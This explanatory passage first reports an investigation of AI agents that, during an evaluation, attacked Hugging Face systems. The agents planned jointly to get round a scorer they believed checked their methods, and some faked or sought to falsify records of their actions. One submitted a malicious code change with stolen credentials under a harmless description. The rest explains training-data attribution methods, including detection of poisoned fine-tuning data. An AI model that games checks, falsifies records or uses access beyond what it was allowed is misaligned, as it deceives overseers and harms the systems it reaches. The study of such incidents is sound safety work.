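Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. For many agents this was impossible, because the weakness in their program could not be used in that way. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, complete with their written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Several kinds of evidence supported the conclusion about motive:

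- The agents already had the answers. They had worked out how to calculate the flags before the attack began, so they had little need to steal them.
- They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Their messages and reasoning describe large joint projects to get round this check.
- Many were already confident that no legitimate solution to their task existed.
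- One agent that coordinated much of this work sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the evaluation. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may simply have stopped running.

The stated motive thus fits what the agents did, but it rests on a mistake, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks, so an investigator who knew only how the scoring worked would have found the attack senseless. The agents' written reasoning explains the attack by showing that they believed the scorer did check.

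The transcripts also contain indirect evidence about how candid the agents' reasoning was. At least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents assumed this. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it. The agents' open discussion of cheating is some reason to trust their written reasoning, just as people tend to believe a witness who admits to something damaging. But an agent can write freely about its plans and still leave out something that influenced its decision.

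### How confident the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, but say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. One reason is that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens and the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had run about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

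One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk described the analysis as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in it but admit they might have missed one. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that he doubts this will remain true of future models.

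The records also had gaps. At least 96 transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing overall, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. So the missing records are unlikely to have hidden a different motive shared by most of the agents, but could have hidden one held by a few.

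The most serious limitation was that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. Nobody could vary the agents' inputs, probe their activity or patch it. The conclusion about motive is therefore an interpretation of what the agents wrote and did, and it does not identify the internal process that led from an impossible task to an attack.

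With access to the model, the investigators could have tested the motive directly. They could have restarted agents from just before they joined the attack, with all outside connections simulated, and truthfully told half of them that the scorer checked only the flag. If the wish to understand the scorer was the main motive, far fewer of the informed agents would have joined than of the others. If just as many had joined, some other motive, such as a general tendency to help other agents, would have become more likely.

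Running the model would also help answer a question outside the scope of this investigation. METR had earlier proposed that investigators of such incidents ask whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. Transcripts can suggest an answer, but they cover only the circumstances that occurred. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR estimates that an investigation of the full scope it proposed could take weeks or months.

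## Tracing the reason back to the training history

Suppose the investigators have shown that robot A's response to the pallet outweighed its response to the person. They may still want to know how the network came to work this way. The factory images might have included too few people standing behind pallets, or the robot might have learned during one busy week that braking near pallets wastes time. The argument's sixth premise is that nobody can trace a failure back to a cause like these.

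Training-data attribution is an attempt to trace the reason for a failure back to the system's training history. It estimates how the system's behaviour would differ if some of its training examples had been absent or changed.

### Leaving out one example

The most direct test is to retrain the network without a suspected example and compare the two networks. Testing every example this way takes one training run per example, so a million examples at an hour per run would take about 114 years of computing.

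An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula:

I(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, calculated at the finished weights.
- H is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average loss over all n training examples. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they move. They move far where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it is steep.
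- ∇L(test) is the gradient of the loss on the case under investigation, such as the accident scene paired with the command to brake. The ᵀ lays its numbers out in a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient.

The result, I, is the rate at which the test loss changes as z's weight in training increases. If the rate is positive, z made the network worse on the test case. Leaving z out reduces its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I/n.

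The single-weight network from the first section, with its loss (wx − y)², now has ten training examples, all with x = 1. Nine have the target y = 1, and the tenth, z, has the target y = 2. The average loss is lowest at w = 1.1, where its curvature is 2. The test case has x = 1 and the target y = 0, so its loss at this weight is 1.21.

∇L(z) = 2(1.1 − 2) = −1.8

∇L(test) = 2(1.1 − 0) = 2.2

I = −2.2 × ½ × (−1.8) = 1.98

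The formula predicts that leaving out z lowers the test loss by 1.98/10 = 0.198. Retraining on the other nine examples gives w = 1 and a test loss of 1, so the true reduction is 0.21.

The estimate is close because this network's loss is bowl-shaped and training has reached the bottom, as the formula assumes. A deep network's loss has no single lowest point, and developers often stop training before reaching any minimum, so H may have no usable inverse. For a robot with 50 million weights, H would also have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries and fill 10,000 TB at 4 bytes each. Practical methods use approximations of H that always have an inverse and that a computer never has to store in full. Zhu and Cangelosi cite several studies in which the estimates for neural networks differed from the results of retraining.

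### When the shuffle matters more than the example

Two training runs on the same data already produce different networks, and this difference can be much larger than the effect of one example. Suppose leaving out z changes average accuracy by δ = 0.01 percentage points, which is one test image in 10,000. Suppose also that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 points, about as much as Summers and Dinneen measured. If a developer trains k networks with z and k without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). For δ to be twice this error, the developer needs

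k = 8σ²/δ² = 8 × 0.04/0.0001 = 3,200

networks of each kind.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses this point to defend influence functions. Critics had found that the estimates poorly predict what happens when someone retrains a network without one example. The paper argues that if the result of a single retraining is mostly noise, we should expect poor predictions even when the estimate of the average effect is right.

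Using the same seed for both runs does not solve the problem, because leaving out z still changes at least one batch, and training can amplify that change just as it amplifies a change of one bit. The two networks may then disagree on a tenth of the test images, but leaving out almost any other example might have caused as much disagreement.

Influence scores also vary from run to run. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

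The single-weight network, trained on its original two examples, shows how order can have this effect. Its weight ended at 1.24 when (x = 1, y = 3) came first and at 1.56 when it came last. Without that example, the weight would have ended at 1.20, so the example shifted it by 0.04 in the first case and by 0.36, nine times as much, in the second. The example has more influence when it comes last because the step on the other example, (2, 2), reduces any earlier difference to a fifth. In Panda and colleagues' network, the earlier position gave more influence.

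Panda and colleagues also compared the sets of influential examples that a method selects in different runs. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of examples the two sets shared by the number of distinct examples across both. If two sets of ten share five examples, the overlap is 5/15, or about 0.33. Average overlap was low for classical influence functions and two newer methods, TracIn and TRAK, when the runs differed only in the order of the data. A developer who deletes the "most harmful" examples identified in one run may therefore see little benefit in the next.

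### Attribution across many runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a random draw from all the networks that a dataset could produce. They use distributional attribution to study how removing an example changes this whole range of outcomes, including its average and spread.

A measure of influence based on average outputs can miss a change in how often networks fail. Suppose that every network trained with z has a braking output of 0.6 on the accident scene. Without z, half of them have an output of 0.3 and half have 0.9. The average is 0.6 in both cases, so the measure gives z no influence. But a robot brakes only if its output is above 0.5, so removing z raises the share of networks that fail from zero to half.

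Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they trained networks to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. For a network that reads handwritten digits, they predicted which examples' removal would change the spread of a measurement but barely change its average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

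Their method needs only one set of training runs. A developer trains a number of networks on all the data, estimates how removing z would shift each network's output, and compares the shifted outputs with the originals. Influence functions can supply these estimates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an influence function approximates the effect of an example on a long training run even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. The conditions include a learning rate that shrinks in a particular way and weights that settle in a minimum.

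Panda and colleagues define a training example's influence by how easily one could tell networks trained with it from networks trained without it. They also show why no single number can measure influence for every purpose. Suppose removing example d₁ always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing d₂ raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. The average gain is the same. A developer who can train only once should remove d₁, but one who can train many networks and keep the best should remove d₂.

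Retraining hundreds of times to measure this would take a lot of computation, so their method estimates it from many points within one run. At each point, it measures how similar the gradient on the test case is to the gradients on training examples, with and without the suspected ones. The further apart the two sets of measurements are, the higher the influence score. The team added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to the data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model. More than 60% of the added examples appeared in the top fifth of the method's ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that uses only average similarity. The scores also varied 64% less across three runs, relative to their size. However, the poisoned examples all pushed the model in one direction, which probably makes them easier to find than the scattered origins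 of an ordinary fault.

### Attribution within one run

An accident investigator wants to know about one network and has little use for the average of all the networks that training might have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the expected error of any prediction into two parts:

average of (prediction − outcome)² = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

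A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, which does not depend on the method. Single-model attribution removes the second part by fixing the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice. The question is then how this particular network would have turned out if only the data had been different.

Ilyas and Engstrom give each example an importance, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the example is left out. They then work backwards through the training run:

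1. At the end of training, calculate how the behaviour of interest depends on each number in the final trained state.
2. Load the trained state and the batch from one step earlier. Calculate how a small change in the importance of each example in that batch would have altered the behaviour through this step.
3. Calculate how the behaviour depends on each number in that earlier state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the start of training.
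5. Add up the contributions of each example over all the steps that used it.

Suppose the single-weight network trains on (1, 3) first, and the behaviour we want to explain is its final weight. The last step used (2, 2) and moved the weight from 2.2 to 1.24, so (2, 2) contributed −0.96. The first step used (1, 3) and raised the weight by 0.2. The last step multiplies any earlier difference in the weight by 0.2, so (1, 3) contributed 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the shift we found by leaving it out.

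The calculation needs the trained state at every step, including the optimiser values. *GUILD* (2026) explains that the program can rebuild most of these states from saved checkpoints. Investigators therefore need the checkpoints, the training data in its original order, and a training process they can repeat exactly.

For one behaviour, the whole procedure takes about three to five times as much computation as the original training. It produces a score for every training example, and the same scores predict the effect of leaving out any group of examples (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). Each additional behaviour requires more computation, but an investigator may need to explain only one.

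Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by retraining many times, each time without a random 1% of the training examples. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a 9-layer image network and 0.97 for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The older methods they tested reached at most 0.25 on the image network and did no better than guessing on the language model. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because the scores describe the effects of small changes.

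The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training programs are not, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust some of them. One simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. This remedy fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that image networks are most sensitive at the very beginning of training, but it leaves the examples from those early steps without scores.

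### How far back the calculation reaches

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half the training text came from the web, and the rest was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and lines of code. The test problems required the models to add and then multiply, an order that never appeared in training.

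The team checked the scores for a short stretch of training by removing a random 1% of its text blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser values and data order. The table shows how well the predicted ranking of the removals matched the actual ranking.

| Model | Training steps covered | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | 30,518 (the full run) | 0.17 and 0.22 (two seeds) |
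| 86 million weights | 400 | −0.08 |
| 86 million weights | 200 | 0.28 |
| 86 million weights | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 152 million weights | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The full run failed partly because the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this multiplies them by more than 10⁵², while the largest number in the standard 32-bit format is about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were too large to represent. Lee and colleagues then limited the growth, which made every score finite, but the predictions were still statistically indistinguishable from guesses. Larger batches also seemed to help in the short stretches, but the researchers could not fully separate the effect of batch size from the effect of the number of steps.

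Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When the team changed the seed, the correlation between the old and new rankings of individual blocks was only 0.00 to 0.08. Patterns among whole categories of text were much more stable. Across runs, worked examples and single facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Lee and colleagues also removed whole categories and continued training from a checkpoint at which the larger model had just begun to solve the problems. Without worked examples, it solved none of the 200 test problems. When they removed the same number of random blocks instead, it solved an average of 148. Worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the format as well as for the arithmetic.

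Investigators should be wary of attributions that merely look sensible. A method that uses less compute, comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, gave scores that had almost no correlation with the results of retraining, even though its ratings seemed plausible. For a test of arithmetic, it rated arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

A designer planning the next version of a robot should use distributional attribution or look at whole categories of data, because the next training run will shuffle the data differently. Accident investigators need single-model attribution, if the necessary records exist. If robot A takes one training step a minute, 100 steps cover less than two hours of driving, so the investigators first have to find the right two hours. They could run the accident scene through robot A's saved checkpoints, find the two between which it stopped braking, and score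 the steps in that interval. They should then repeat those steps without the highest-scoring recordings and check whether the robot still brakes. This will not work well if the braking output declined slowly over months, or if the fault was already in the factory image and the factory kept no records.

### When the learner chooses its own data

Both forms of attribution assume that leaving out one example does not change the others. That assumption is false for robot A, which avoided the loading dock after its wheels slipped there and so recorded fewer people.

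The investigators could ask what would have happened if the robot had not learned from the slip but had then received exactly the same recordings. They could also ask what would have happened if, without learning from the slip, it had gone on driving and collecting its own data. Rege shows that these questions can have very different answers.

Suppose that robots with a lot of practice at the dock brake in 99% of test scenes and the others brake in 90%. After learning from the slip, a robot has a 20% chance of getting that practice. If it had not learned from the slip, the chance would have been 70%. The slip has no direct effect on how the network responds to people. With the later recordings held fixed, leaving it out therefore changes nothing. If the robot collects new recordings, the expected braking rate rises from

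0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 90 = 91.8% to 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 90 = 96.3%.

For small changes in how much the learner takes from an event, Rege gives the general relation:

full effect = average effect with later data fixed + Σ Q̇(c) F(c)

The sum covers every possible future c. Q̇(c) is the rate at which its probability changes, and F(c) is the final result in that future, such as the braking rate. In ordinary training the data are fixed, so Q̇ is zero and only the first term remains.

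The two answers can even have opposite signs. Suppose a learner with two options, like the one in the section on experience, tries the worse option and gets no reward. If we hold the later data fixed, this event can appear to have harmed the final learner. If we let the learner choose again, the event may have helped, because it moved the learner towards the better option sooner.

Even a very detailed log may not show what effect the slip had. Suppose a scheduling program reads robot A's internal confidence and gives busier routes to more confident robots. Two such programs could have given robot A the same routes, but would have given it different routes if it had learned slightly less from the slip. The logs would then be identical even though the slip had a different effect in each case. Rege proves that the problem remains even if the investigator knows the probability of every possible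 future and how the altered learner would respond to each one.

The effect can be calculated from logged data if several conditions hold:

- The learner influences later data only through its actions. People may react to where the robot drives, but nothing in its surroundings may depend directly on its weights.
- The investigator knows the learning rule and the probability of each action in each situation.
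- Every future that the altered learner could encounter was also possible for the original one.
- The investigator can calculate the final result of interest from the logged data.

The investigator can then reweight the recorded futures. If the original robot chose the dock with probability 0.2 and the altered one would choose it with probability 0.6, a recorded future with one such choice counts three times as much, and a future with two counts nine times as much.

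Robot A probably does not meet these conditions. If it always took the highest-scoring route, it had no chance of taking another, so its log contains nothing about the drives an altered robot would have made. The formula also averages over many possible futures, but robot A recorded only one. Investigators with the necessary records may be able to trace which recordings moved its weights towards the failure, contrary to the sixth premise, but they usually cannot establish from the log alone whether the accident would still have happened without the slip.

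The difference between the two answers is smaller if the robot learns slowly. Rege shows that in a model with two options, the difference shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either option. Halving the learning rate cuts the difference to about a quarter, so the calculation with fixed recordings becomes a good approximation when learning is slow enough. Manufacturers could also let robots choose randomly between safe routes and record the probability of each choice, which would give investigators some evidence about the routes a robot did not usually take.
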